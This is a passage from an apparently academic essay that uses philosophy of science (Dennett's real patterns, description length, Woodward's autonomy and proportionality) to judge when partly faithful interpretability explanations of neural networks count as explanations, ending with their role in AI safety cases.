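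This standard works best if each network has only one ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does, using an argument that philosophers have long made about science. They say it would be a miracle if an explanation predicted the activations at every layer but was far from the truth. But Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms that aligned with the same small network, and almost any algorithm can fit if the alignment is unrestricted. These results don't refute Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who ask for more than correct outputs after swaps, but they show that more than one explanation can pass demanding tests.

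Ayonrinde and Jaburi also grant that the right level of precision depends on the researcher's goals. Someone who wants guarantees about a critical AI system may need a more precise explanation than someone who only wants to steer it. This brings them closer to Potochnik, but tolerating lower precision only justifies approximation. M could be good enough for some purpose, but its errors would not make it better than M*. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), says that good explanations compress observations and uncover the network's internal structures. These aims can conflict, because M is better at compressing observations and M* is better at uncovering internal structures.

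### Does simplification rule out explanation?

Mazviita Chirimuuta and Carrie Figdor debated a similar issue in neuroscience, where artificial neural networks are the simplified models and the brain is the system to explain. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, Chirimuuta argues that scientists idealize to manage complexity and to isolate the causes that people want to control. She thinks it is unrealistic to demand that good science represent things exactly as they are, because successful science so often idealizes. But in her book *The Brain Abstracted*, she claims that the brain is too complex for a single general theory of how it produces cognition.

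Figdor, in *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, doesn't see why this follows. A tourist map leaves out most of a town but can still show where the landmarks are. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of nerve impulses captures something about neural activity without explaining all of it. For Figdor, the key question is which of the omitted features matter, and why.

Chirimuuta replied that artificial networks omit features that matter for cognition, such as the anatomy of neurons and much of the brain's chemistry. She accepts that partial theories can explain, but not that one theory could capture all the relevant relationships. This is because she ties explanation to understanding and thinks people can't make sense of relationships in more than about ten dimensions. Figdor wasn't convinced that an explanation has to provide understanding.

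Both sides therefore accept that a simplified model can explain something. Their disagreement matters more for models that fit perfectly. Suppose a circuit like M* needed 5,000 unrelated exceptions to match a network, and nobody could follow it. If explanation requires understanding, this circuit doesn't explain the network, and a simple algorithm with some errors may be the best explanation people can have. Otherwise, the long circuit is the explanation and the simple algorithm only summarizes it. Figdor's question about omitted features is easier to answer for artificial networks than for brains, because researchers can restore an omitted component and check whether the output changes.

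## Partial fit as a real pattern with noise

If an algorithm that predicts 72% of swaps is an idealization, it is false of the network, but we still need to say what it gets right. In *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), a University of Arizona interview about a book of the same name, the philosopher Tyler Millhouse rejects the common view that all scientific models are to some extent useful fictions. He thinks information theory can explain how we can still learn something about reality from an imperfect model. The idea goes back to Daniel Dennett, who used it to argue that beliefs are real even though they predict people's behavior imperfectly.

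### Bars and dots

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, prints six copies of a picture of five black bars. Each copy has ten rows of 90 dots, alternating between ten black and ten white. The program that generates the copies adds random errors, from 1% of the dots in the clearest copy to 50% in the worst, which looks like pure noise.

To decide whether the bars are really there, Dennett asks how many bits (yes-or-no answers) it would take to send someone an exact copy. Giving the color of each dot takes 900 bits. It may be shorter to send "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has found that description. Petersen, in *Multiple Patterns, Multiple Explanations*, states a similar condition, which we can write as

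$$L(\text{model}) + L(\text{errors}) < L(\text{data})$$

where L is a length in bits. A more complicated model has to pay for itself with fewer errors. This way of comparing models is known as minimum description length.

If a share e of the items are errors, scattered at random, the best code needs about h(e) bits per item to say which ones they are:

$$h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

For 900 dots, encoding the exceptions takes 73 bits at 1% noise, 730 at 25% and 900 at 50%. At 50%, that is as long as the full list, so describing the bars as well only makes the message longer.

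### Counting bits in 1,000 swaps

The same calculation works for a neural network. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts 700 of 1,000 interchange interventions. The person receiving the message knows the base and source of each swap, so we only need to send the network's outputs. If there are k possible outputs and we have no reason to expect one more than another, each takes log₂ k bits. With the algorithm, we need h(0.3) bits per swap to say where it fails, plus log₂(k − 1) bits for each failure to say which other output the network gave. If the failures are scattered at random and spread evenly over the other outputs, the saving per swap is

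$$\log_2 k - h(0.3) - 0.3\log_2(k-1)$$

| | Two possible outputs | Ten possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Listing all 1,000 outputs | 1,000 bits | 3,322 bits |
| Listing only the algorithm's errors | 881 bits | 1,832 bits |
| Total saving | 119 bits | 1,490 bits |
| Saving per swap | 0.12 bits | 1.49 bits |

An algorithm that is right 70% of the time captures a weak pattern when there are two outputs and a strong one when there are ten. With two outputs, a guess is already right half the time, so the algorithm removes little of the uncertainty.

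We must also count the bits needed to state the algorithm. At 8 bits per character, a saving of 119 bits covers an algorithm of about 15 characters, and a saving of 1,490 bits covers one of about 186. *Real patterns and indispensability*, by Suñé and Martínez, gives a function that only joins a string to a copy of itself, and it takes about 54 characters, or 432 bits. An algorithm of that length would fail the test on 1,000 swaps with two outputs. It would pass on 4,000, because we state the algorithm only once but save bits on every swap.

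Comparing against a uniform baseline often gives the algorithm too much credit. If a network outputs "true" after 70% of swaps, always guessing "true" saves the same 119 bits without any algorithm. Petersen makes a similar point about a long string with more 1s than 0s. We can use the surplus to compress the string, but that doesn't explain why there are more 1s.

This problem affects the AND network, where the algorithm got 26 of 32 swaps right. The network outputs "true" after only two swaps, so always guessing "false" is right 30 times. The algorithm still carries some information, since both "true" outputs are among the eight swaps where it predicts "true". Listing the outputs takes about 10.8 bits if we know only how rare "true" is, and 6.5 bits if we also have the algorithm. But stating the algorithm takes more than the 4.3 bits it saves, so by this test the 32 outputs alone don't justify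 it.

### Patterns in the errors

Listing the errors takes 881 bits if the failures are scattered at random. Suppose instead that a short rule sorts the swaps into two equal groups, and that the algorithm fails on 10% of one group and 50% of the other. The overall failure rate is still 30%, but listing the errors now takes 234 bits for the first group and 500 for the second. This saves 147 bits, so the rule is worth adding if we can state it in fewer. If there are only two possible outputs, we also learn from the rule that the algorithm does no better than a coin flip on the second group.

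Sometimes adding a rule to the high-level model removes all of its errors. In the simplified adding network, 28% of swaps fail, so identifying the failures among 1,000 swaps takes about 855 bits, and recording the network's answers in those cases takes more. If we add the rule that the network keeps its old total whenever the copied sum is above 13, the model predicts every swap correctly and we no longer need that list.

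Dennett describes two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown finds a further pattern in what Jones treats as noise, and gets the error rate down to 5%. Brown says Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that his pattern is making him just as rich, because it takes less work and lets him place more bets. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that choosing between them depends on things like how dangerous errors are and how much calculation people can manage.

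Minimum description length is stricter than Dennett's test because it selects the description with the shortest total length, including the bits needed to correct its errors, while Dennett's test only requires a description to be shorter than the full list. We can see the difference in the equality network that treats a circle followed by an oval as equal. The simple circuit, M, fails on 1% of swaps, and M* adds the exception and never fails. Specifying which of the 100 possible pairs is the exception takes about 7 bits. For 50 swaps, correcting M's errors takes only about 4 bits, so M gives the shorter total. For 1,000 swaps, correcting them takes about 81 bits, so M* gives the shorter total if the rest of the exception can be stated in fewer than about 74 bits. M is therefore preferred only when there are few swaps to describe, whereas both M and M* pass Dennett's test once there are enough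 swaps to make each description shorter than the full list.

### When nothing settles the choice

Dennett goes further and claims that two patterns can support conflicting predictions without either being the true one. He imagines that Brown and Jones each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behavior well over the long run, but they disagree about some important cases, and each is right in some of them. If nobody can find a pattern that explains when each theory is right, Dennett thinks no deeper fact makes one of them the correct account of her beliefs.

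Dennett describes a closer parallel to neural networks in a footnote. Two people agree exactly on what a machine will do but interpret it as running different programs. Both think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which cases are errors. Dennett says the question of which program the machine is really running "has no answer." He would presumably say the same about whether the equality network misrepresents the circle and oval or correctly follows M*, since someone who uses M and knows about the exception can make the same predictions as someone who uses M*.

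Two imperfect algorithms can also tie. Suppose each is right on 700 of 1,000 swaps with two possible outputs, so each saves 119 bits. They agree on 600 swaps, where they are right 500 times, and disagree on 400, where each is right 200 times. Using both algorithms saves 210 bits, not counting the bits needed to state them. Petersen proposes a measure of competition that is 0 when two patterns provide separate information and 1 when the weaker one adds nothing. He applies it to information about the best possible explanation, which we rarely have. Applying it instead to the bits saved here gives about 0.2, so the algorithms mostly complement each other.

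But two algorithms such as "add X and Y first" and "add Y and Z first" could each be right about different inputs, or they could give conflicting accounts of the same step, and compression doesn't distinguish these cases. Researchers can look for a property of the inputs that predicts which algorithm will be right, or run new swaps on which the two make different predictions. Dennett's argument applies only if the two algorithms keep doing equally well on such tests.

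### Patterns without a better rival

To limit the number of real patterns, James Ladyman and Don Ross (2007) added two main requirements to compression. A real pattern must be "projectible", meaning it supports predictions about unobserved cases, and no simpler real pattern may support the same predictions.

Alpaca's alignment in the price task meets the first requirement at least partly, because it still worked with a new price range. The alignment for the network with random weights doesn't meet it, however well it compressed the original swaps.

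Suñé and Martínez show that the second requirement doesn't work as intended. Their example is a data set of three random 200-megabyte strings followed by a copy of all three. The first string is a real pattern in the data because it occurs twice. If we attach another 200 megabytes of random digits to it, the result should not count as a real pattern, but it does, because it still carries information about the data and nothing shorter can reproduce the whole data set, which would take 600 megabytes. In the same way, we could pad an algorithm with steps that do nothing.

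Their solution is to call a pattern Q dispensable if there is a simpler pattern P such that adding Q to P doesn't shorten the description of the data D:

$$K(D \mid P, Q) = K(D \mid P) \quad\text{and}\quad K(P) < K(Q)$$

Here K is the length of the shortest program that produces a string, and whatever follows the bar is input that doesn't count toward that length. This rules out the padded pattern but doesn't decide between M and M*. Neither is dispensable in favor of the other, because M* also gives the exception and M is simpler.

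### Is compression too cheap?

The length of a program depends on the language we write it in. If a language had a single command for the equality task, the algorithm would take very few bits to write. Suñé and Martínez give the standard reply that changing languages shifts every length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the data. That amount matters little for very large data sets, but when the whole saving is 119 bits, the choice of language can easily determine whether there is a pattern.

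They also point out that anyone can make a random string into a real pattern by writing it down twice and calling the result a data set, so they require data from actual research. This requirement doesn't fully protect interpretability research, because researchers choose the swaps. An algorithm can gain or lose bits when researchers include more swaps of a kind on which it does well.

We should also count the bits needed to specify the alignment. If we try 1,024 alignments on pure noise, the best one may save up to about 10 bits by luck, so the more alignments we can choose from, the more bits we should count for the choice. A direction in a layer with 4,096 neurons requires 4,095 numbers, which take 32,760 bits at 8 bits each. An algorithm with ten possible outputs and a 30% failure rate would need about 22,000 swaps to save that many bits. Millhouse holds a similar view. According to the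 Santa Fe Institute's summary, the more complex the interpretation a pattern needs, the less real the pattern is likely to be.

Counting the bits needed to describe the alignment still doesn't exclude the stored answers that let almost any algorithm fit. Anyone who has the network and the algorithm can rebuild those answers from a short recipe, so a perfect fit still takes very few bits to describe, even though the answers would take up a great deal of space if written out in full.

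In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) argues that neither prediction nor compression can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any pattern is present in any data set if we allow enough noise. If we reject a pattern because it is noisier in new data, we have only chosen a noise limit. Compression also depends on what else affects the data. If a pattern with a real cause gives the shortest description in one experiment, we can change the other causes so that a bogus pattern gives the shortest description in the next, even though the real cause still affects the data.

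In the adding network, for example, the swapped neurons may still push the output toward the predicted total even when the second copy outweighs them. A failure to compress the outputs therefore doesn't show that a mechanism is absent.

McAllister concludes that all patterns are real, because something in the world must cause every part of the data. This doesn't make every explanation of a network true. For example, a high-level model aligned to dead neurons can predict some of the network's outputs correctly, even though something other than those neurons causes the outputs.

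In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) judges patterns by their usefulness instead of by counting bits. On his view, a pattern is real if theories that include it explain and predict well. A fluid is real, for example, because physicists couldn't in practice calculate its large-scale behavior atom by atom. This test gives a reason to reject the stored answers, which predict nothing about new inputs, but it sets no limit on how many errors a useful theory may make.

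### Patterns in outputs and patterns in mechanisms

Dennett also made pictures of bars with a program that scattered black dots most densely around five positions. It then picked small groups of dots at random and gave every dot in a group the group's majority color. Sharp edges appeared although no instruction specified them. More edges are one dot out of place in these pictures than in the earlier ones, so a careful observer can tell which process made a picture. Dennett thinks it can be reasonable to ignore the difference and describe both kinds as bars.

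That is fine for predicting dots, but interpretability researchers usually want to know how a model produces its outputs. Column addition gives a very short description of a language model's correct sums, even if the model computes them with a collection of heuristics. Researchers have to intervene on the model to find out which steps it uses.

Dennett argues that his patterns have causal power. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which would draw more people in New York than in Tokyo. Changing what the sign means to passers-by affects the size of the crowd more predictably than changing its color, so the meaning is a cause that people can test by manipulating it. But this experiment changes the input to people's minds, not a state inside them. The equivalent for a network is changing the prompt, which doesn't show that a particular group of neurons carries a variable.

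Compression can take interventions into account if the data include their results. *Algorithmic Causal Structure Emerging Through Compression* (2025) tries to connect compression to causal models by using data from several environments that share most of their mechanisms. Swaps are a natural source of such data because each one overrides part of the network and leaves the rest unchanged. Andersen's *Patterns, Information, and Causation* (2017) treats causes as patterns with a stated tolerance for noise. On that view, a partial sum with imprecise activations could still cause the network's answer.

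Researchers also have to decide what to compress. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) evaluates sparse autoencoders by description length, or how briefly they can describe activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) looks for short descriptions of the parameters that matter on each input, but warns that these are only a proxy for a short description of the computation. A short description may also be hard to understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats the link between compression and interpretability as a conjecture that may fail for some models.

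Ladyman argues in *Patterns All The Way Up* that scientists accept something as real when different kinds of evidence point to it. Physicists and chemists, for example, accepted atoms after several unrelated methods gave matching counts of them. By this standard, a good score on swaps isn't enough for the adding network. If some neurons carry X + Y, they should also vary with X + Y in ordinary runs, and disabling them should disrupt the network's additions unless another copy takes over.

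## Whether imperfect abstraction refutes autonomy

An algorithm can be a real pattern in a network's behavior and still omit details that affect the answer. A critic of explanatory autonomy could turn this into a refutation:

1. A high-level explanation is autonomous only if low-level details make no difference to the outcome once the high-level variables are fixed.
2. When an interchange intervention fails, low-level details make a difference even though the high-level variables are fixed.
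3. In nearly every trained network, some interchange interventions fail.
4. Therefore, high-level explanations of trained networks are not autonomous.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute, since exact abstraction is rare in trained networks. The first two premises are weaker, because some swaps fail for reasons unrelated to low-level details, and several defenders of autonomy never required those details to be completely irrelevant.

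### What conditional irrelevance requires

Premise 1 is a strict reading of conditional irrelevance. Woodward's full definition has three parts:

- some interventions on the high-level variables change the outcome;
- some interventions on the low-level variables change the outcome;
- once an intervention has fixed the high-level variables, no further change to the low-level variables that is consistent with those values changes the outcome.

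For a group of neurons that carries one high-level variable, we can write the last part as

$$\tau(h) = \tau(h') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{L}(b, h) = \mathcal{L}(b, h')$$

Here h and h′ are two activation patterns of the group, τ gives the value that the alignment assigns to a pattern, and L(b, h) is the network's output on base b when we set the group to h. If two patterns have the same value, they must lead to the same output on every base. Swaps can test this directly, because copying in a pattern with the same value as the one it replaces should leave the output unchanged.

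Dead neurons pass this test too, but the other two parts of the definition rule them out. So researchers also need swaps that put in a different value and change the output.

The AND network with an IIA of 81.25% shows how the condition can fail. Each neuron carries one input plus a small extra from the other, and the network outputs "true" if the two neurons sum to more than 1. When p is true, the first neuron reads 0.45 or 0.50, depending on q. When q is true, the second reads 0.50 or 0.55, depending on p. There are therefore four ways to make both variables true:

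| | Second neuron at 0.50 | Second neuron at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron at 0.45 | 0.95, "false" | 1.00, "false" |
| First neuron at 0.50 | 1.00, "false" | 1.05, "true" |

The algorithm outputs "true" in all four cases, so the details matter even with both variables fixed. All six failed swaps come from the three "false" cells. Only two of the six replace a state with one that has the same value. If we ran only same-value swaps, 14 out of 16 would pass and we would miss the other four failures. Comparing all the ways of fixing the variables is better.

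Conditional irrelevance also depends on which outcome we want to explain. If we lower the threshold to 0.94, the details no longer affect the answer, but they still affect the sum, which ranges from 0.95 to 1.05. An explanation of the answer would then be autonomous, but an explanation of how far the network was from changing its answer would not.

### Three causes of failure

A swap can fail because states with the same high-level value have different effects. Woodward calls such interventions "ambiguous" in *Downward Causation and Levels*, because setting the variable to a value has no definite result until we say how the value is realized. He counts the variable as a cause only if all, or almost all, realizations of a value have the same effect. When this requirement isn't met, premise 2 is true, because the low-level details make a difference.

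Swaps can also fail because the high-level rule is wrong. Suppose a network answers "true" only when both pairs of objects match, whereas the three-step equality algorithm also answers "true" when neither pair matches. Every state that represents "different" may have the same effect in this network. The swaps fail because the algorithm's last step is wrong, and we can correct that step without referring to neurons.

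The network that treats a circle followed by an oval as equal is a less obvious case of a wrong rule. The algorithm assigns this pair the value "different", but copying the network's state for the pair into another run has the effect of "same", so two "different" states appear to have different effects. If the copied state acts like an ordinary "same" state in every run, the only mistake is in the step that computes the variable from the shapes. If it acted like "same" in some runs and "different" in others, correcting that step wouldn't be enough.

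Finally, researchers may have looked for the variable in the wrong place. If they swap neurons that don't carry the partial sum, or that carry only one of its two copies, the swap doesn't set the variable to the new value. Premise 2 is then false, because it assumes that the swap fixed the high-level variables.

| Cause of failure | What further swaps should show | What would repair the explanation |
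|---|---|---|
| Same value, different effects | Two sources with the same value give different outputs on the same base | Low-level detail, or more high-level values |
| Wrong rule | Sources with the same value agree, but not with the algorithm | A new rule for the same variables |
| Wrong place | Another part of the network, or a larger part, gives the predicted outputs | A new alignment |

The overall score doesn't distinguish these causes. The two versions of the simplified adding network both had an IIA of 72%. In the version that fails whenever the copied sum is above 13, every state that carries a 14 has the same effect, so we can predict the output without looking at the activations. In the version with scattered failures, some states that carry a 9 work and others don't. Only the scattered failures are evidence against autonomy, and even they might depend on a high-level variable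 that nobody has considered, such as whether Z is even.

A failure of the relevant kind also counts only against a particular alignment. In the AND network, we could stop assigning one neuron to each variable and read p from the first of these combinations and q from the second:

$$0.5h_1 - 0.05h_2 = 0.2225p \qquad 0.45h_2 - 0.05h_1 = 0.2225q$$

The extras now cancel. If we swap one combination and hold the other fixed, the network always ends up in a state that some ordinary input produces, and all 32 swaps give the correct output. The network and its threshold are the same as before. The low-level details seemed to matter because the old alignment counted part of q as a detail of p.

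This success is less impressive than it looks because, for ordinary inputs, each combination of p and q now corresponds to exactly one state of the two neurons, which leaves no details to be irrelevant. Woodward's *BATTER (MAN)ING FUNDAMENTALISM* (2023) calls a theory "trivially autonomous" from another if it reproduces every distinction in the other. The same problem arises if we repair an algorithm by adding values. We could split "different" into "strongly different" and "weakly different", then keep splitting until the algorithm listed every activation pattern. It would then satisfy conditional irrelevance but explain nothing that the network's own description didn't. A claim of autonomy is interesting only if the high-level model has far fewer distinctions than the network.

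### Autonomy by degrees

Premise 1 is also stricter than Woodward's requirement. He treats complete irrelevance of the low-level details as a limiting case and accepts weaker versions, in which the details matter only for a few exceptional low-level states or don't matter within a large range that includes the most likely values. In the 2023 comments, he asks that the dependencies in a high-level theory be correct "up to some acceptable level of approximation". Only the dependencies have to meet this standard. For example, a two-dimensional model of a three-dimensional system can correctly describe how one quantity depends on another, even though its number of dimensions is not approximately right.

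A theory can also need some kinds of low-level information and not others. Engineers can use the equations of fluid flow without tracking molecules, but they need the fluid's viscosity, which depends on those molecules. Similarly, the retrieval formula that Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted to language models has no terms for neurons, but its weights have to come from measurements of the network.

Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, objects to treating autonomy as either complete or an illusion. Her condition uses probabilities. If A is the outcome, B is a high-level fact and b is the low-level state that realizes B, then A is autonomous from b given B when b affects the probability of A, but

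$$P(A \mid B, b) \approx P(A \mid B)$$

One of her examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A "glider" is a pattern of cells that travels diagonally across the grid. We can predict its later position from its current one, whatever the rest of the grid looks like, unless debris hits the glider. She calls the starting grids that lead to a collision "deviant microstates". In her view, these exceptions make the autonomy partial but don't abolish it.

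When we apply Robertson's formula to a neural network, the left side is always 0 or 1, because fixing all the activations also fixes the network's top answer. Suppose 1% of the states that realize B lead to a different answer. The right side is then 0.99, which differs from the left side by 0.01 for an ordinary state and by 0.99 for a deviant one. The approximation can therefore hold for most states but not all. Robertson reads it this way too when she writes that the low-level facts don't matter most of the time. If 28% of the states are deviant, the difference is 0.28 even for ordinary states, so it is hard to call the two sides approximately equal.

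Robertson describes two ways an imperfect generalization can still have exact conditional irrelevance. The first is to add background conditions that exclude the exceptions, much as an invariance claim states its range. The second is for the exceptions to be truly random, as the mutations behind some cancers may be, so that no low-level detail would help to predict them. A failed swap in a network can't be random, because the activations determine the answer, so only the first way is available for networks.

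She also argues that particular facts, rather than whole theories, are autonomous. Evolutionary biology can explain why European robins migrate without any reference to quantum mechanics, but explaining how they navigate requires it. Similarly, an algorithm might explain a network's answers to addition problems without low-level detail, but explaining the network's confidence in those answers might require that detail.

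### Measuring what the high level loses

Robertson doesn't say how much autonomy a given number of exceptions leaves. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, offer two measures that could help. Proportionality is the idea that a cause should contain enough detail to account for its effect, and no more. Specificity is the extent to which setting the cause determines the effect. For a cause C and an effect E, they define

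$$\text{proportionality} = \frac{I(C;E)}{H(C,E)} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(C;E)}{H(E)}$$

I(C;E) is the number of bits we learn about the effect when we learn how an intervention set the cause. H(E) is our uncertainty about the effect beforehand, and H(C,E) is our uncertainty about the cause and effect together. Proportionality is highest when each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect and vice versa. Specificity is not affected by distinctions in the cause that make no difference to the effect.

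Suppose ten equally common activation patterns encode whether the first pair matches. Five mean "same" and five mean "different". We keep the second pair matched, so the algorithm outputs "true" for "same" and "false" for "different". The network gives the same outputs, except that it outputs "true" for one of the "different" patterns.

The network answers "true" for six of the ten patterns, so H(E) is 0.97 bits. If the high-level variable is "same", no uncertainty about the answer remains. If it is "different", the chance of "true" is one in five, which leaves 0.72 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.36 bits, so the high-level variable provides 0.97 − 0.36 = 0.61 bits of information about the answer. The full activation pattern provides all 0.97 bits.

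| | High-level variable | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality, no exceptions | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Specificity, no exceptions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Proportionality, one exception | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Specificity, one exception | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The variable predicts nine answers out of ten but provides only 63% of the available information about them. It is still more proportional than the activation pattern, which makes ten distinctions to account for two answers. Gebharter and Eronen argue that proportionality is the wrong measure to use in defending autonomy. In their view, an explanation is better when it answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and specificity measures this. A high-level variable can at best be as specific as the states that realize it, because fixing those states also fixes the variable. The two are equally specific in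 the example without exceptions.

Woodward claims only such a tie, since he holds that the high-level explanation is no worse, not that it is better. But Gebharter and Eronen think ties are easily broken. If one realization of a mental state causes another mental state with probability 0.70 and a second realization does so with probability 0.69, there is no tie, and they expect such differences to be common in the brain. They would presumably expect the same of large neural networks.

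Their own measure suggests a milder conclusion. If the two realizations are equally common, ignoring the difference between 0.70 and 0.69 loses less than 0.0001 bits. Ignoring the single exception among the ten patterns loses 0.36 bits, over 4,000 times as much. Both losses break the tie, but only the larger one gives us much reason to look at the activations. Woodward grants that how much loss is acceptable depends partly on the purpose of the explanation, but adds that the rarity and size of the exceptions are facts about the world.

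### Too many variables to choose from

These measures compare a high-level variable with its realizations after someone has chosen the variable. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that the difficulty is in making that choice. She criticizes interventionism, the view behind Woodward's account, which says that causes are whatever we could manipulate to change an effect. Interventionism allows almost anything with two or more values to be a causal variable, and she thinks it therefore can't explain why high-level explanations are sometimes better.

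She returns to the pigeon that pecks at red targets, and argues that proportionality doesn't make "red" a better explanation of the pecking than "scarlet". A low-level variable whose only two values are "scarlet" and "cyan" matches the effect perfectly, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. If we require the variable to cover all the ways in which pecking might come about, "red" ranks below "red, or a tickle, or food, or an electric shock to the brain", which is so broad that it hardly explains anything. Requiring a relationship that holds in many background conditions doesn't help either, because we can write the necessary conditions into the definition of the variable.

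Networks have an even simpler version of this problem. For any base and any group of neurons that can affect its answer, we can define a variable that is 1 if the group's activations lead to "true" and 0 if they don't. Once we fix this variable, no further detail about the group affects the answer. Conditional irrelevance therefore holds exactly in every network, but we learn nothing from the variable about how the network works. So even if an abstraction were perfect, conditional irrelevance alone wouldn't make it a good explanation.

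Woodward replies that the broad variable combines factors that can vary independently. Someone could tickle the pigeon without changing the target, or blindfold it so that only the tickle works. If we keep color and tickling as separate variables, we can say what would happen in each case. He also replaces his old definition of proportionality with a comparative one. Other things being equal, we should prefer the explanation that more fully shows what the outcome depends on. This favors a variable for whether the target is red over one whose only values are scarlet and cyan, because the second leaves out every other color.

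Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, gives a different reason to stop at "red". On his reading of interventionism, an explanation should identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. We learn everything from "red" that we learn from "scarlet rather than cyan", and more. But we can't infer from "red, or a tickle, or food" that changing only the target's color would have prevented the pecking, as we can from "red", because someone might have been tickling the pigeon.

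Both replies also count against the variable that only records whether the activations lead to "true". We can use the equality algorithm to work out that changing the first pair from "same" to "different" would have changed the answer, and what would happen if we changed the second pair as well, but we can't work this out from that variable. This is a good reason to prefer the algorithm's variables to that one, but it doesn't show that they are better than the activations, and Woodward doesn't claim that they are.

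Woodward also argues that we should compare only explanations that people can actually produce, but this argument is weaker for neural networks than for the cases he had in mind. Nobody can derive the behavior of the stock market from particle physics, so economists needn't worry that such a derivation would be a better explanation than theirs. But anyone with a network's files can compute how its output depends on each activation, and Woodward allows that a derivation can count as produced even if people can't follow it. The low-level explanation of a network is therefore a real competitor, and the defense of the algorithm depends almost entirely on whether the omitted details are irrelevant.

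### Functional explanations as sketches of mechanisms

The philosophers Carl Craver, David Kaplan and Gualtiero Piccinini deny that functional explanations in psychology are autonomous from neuroscience. A functional explanation describes what the parts of a system do, such as one process storing a word and another retrieving it. On their view, this is a sketch of a mechanism, which becomes a full explanation when the missing parts are filled in. They think it explains to the extent that its variables correspond to real components of the system and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those components. A model that predicts behavior without any such correspondence doesn't explain it.

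This view fits interpretability research well. If a language model adds with heuristics, mechanists can say that column addition predicts its sums without explaining them. They can also treat a failed swap as a sign of what the sketch is missing, such as a second copy of a variable or a backup head.

Those who want functional explanations to include the mechanisms inside each box have a further argument. Franklin-Hall gives the example of a car that accelerates because someone pressed the gas pedal. An account of the engine also explains the acceleration, and unlike the pedal explanation, it lets us work out what would have happened if the link between pedal and speed had broken. The equality algorithm is limited in the same way as the pedal explanation, because we can't use it to predict what the network would do if someone deleted half of its neurons.

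Defenders of autonomy can accept much of this. An algorithm with a tested alignment already maps each variable to the part of the network that carries it, so it meets the mechanists' demand for correspondence better than most box diagrams in psychology do. The question about deleted neurons concerns a different outcome from the one the algorithm was meant to explain, and Woodward insists on specifying the outcome first. Craver and Kaplan also deny that more detail is always better, since a complete explanation needs only the relevant details. If the activations are irrelevant once the high-level variables are fixed, mechanists have no reason to add them.

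Woodward agrees with the mechanists when the activations are still relevant. He thinks neurobiological variables probably affect many psychological phenomena even when the psychological variables are fixed. In those cases, he thinks an explanation with both kinds of variable is better than a purely psychological one. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call an explanation that omits only irrelevant detail a sketch.

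### When the refutation succeeds

Woodward and Robertson reject premise 1, because they accept autonomy that has exceptions or comes in degrees. Fodor would reject it because he thinks psychology is autonomous if its properties can't be identified with neurobiological ones, and a failed swap doesn't identify them. Gebharter and Eronen are closer to accepting premise 1, since they hold that any loss of information makes a high-level explanation worse. Premise 2 is false of swaps that fail because the rule or the alignment is wrong, so nobody has to accept it as it stands. Mechanists can accept the whole argument and conclude that the algorithm is an incomplete explanation. Franklin-Hall's objection doesn't depend on any of the premises, since it would also apply to a perfect abstraction.

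The refutation can still succeed for a particular network, algorithm and outcome. Researchers would have to show that:

- states with the same high-level value often lead to different outcomes, and not only when a swap puts the network in a state that no input produces;
- the differences remain when they try other reasonable alignments, including ones that cover more of the network;
- no short list of extra values, variables or background conditions predicts which states behave differently;
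- the information lost is too large for the purpose of the explanation.

The second and third conditions are the hardest to meet, because there is always another alignment or another variable to try. A serious search that finds nothing is good evidence that they are met, but not proof. In that case, the best explanation may combine the algorithm with a few low-level variables, as Woodward recommends for psychology. In the worst case, even that won't work, because the outcome depends on thousands of details that no small set of variables can replace. Woodward calls this "model chaos", a term from the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who remark that if all of nature were like this, we would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer.

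## What a partly faithful explanation can support in safety assurance

How much information an explanation can lose and still be useful depends on its purpose. One use is in an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is good enough for a stated purpose. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which introduced it in 1965, and describes its spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The writer of a safety case divides the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. A mismatch between an algorithm and a network therefore matters only if one of those claims depends on the two matching at that point.

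*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes arguments that an AI system lacks the ability to cause some harm from arguments that it has the ability but can be trusted not to use it. Explanations of a network's internals matter mainly for the second kind of argument, because a system can behave well in tests for reasons that don't hold elsewhere.

### Four claims about one mechanism

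Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model's activations that seems to carry whether a request is dangerous. They copy its value from dangerous requests into harmless ones and the other way round, and the model switches between helping and refusing as predicted in 90% of swaps. Random directions do this in only 2%. A safety case could cite this result for any of four claims:

- The model has an internal state that tracks danger and can affect its refusals.
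- This state determines whether the model refuses requests of the kinds tested.
- It will do so for new kinds of request.
- Nothing in the model will make it help with a dangerous request.

The failed swaps are only weak evidence against the claim that such a state exists, since a state can affect refusals even if other things affect them too. Researchers still have to rule out a hidden pathway and check that the direction tracks danger rather than, for example, a few alarming words. A 90% score supports the claim that the state usually determines the refusal for the requests tested. If the failures are mostly on one kind of request, the safety case should exclude that kind.

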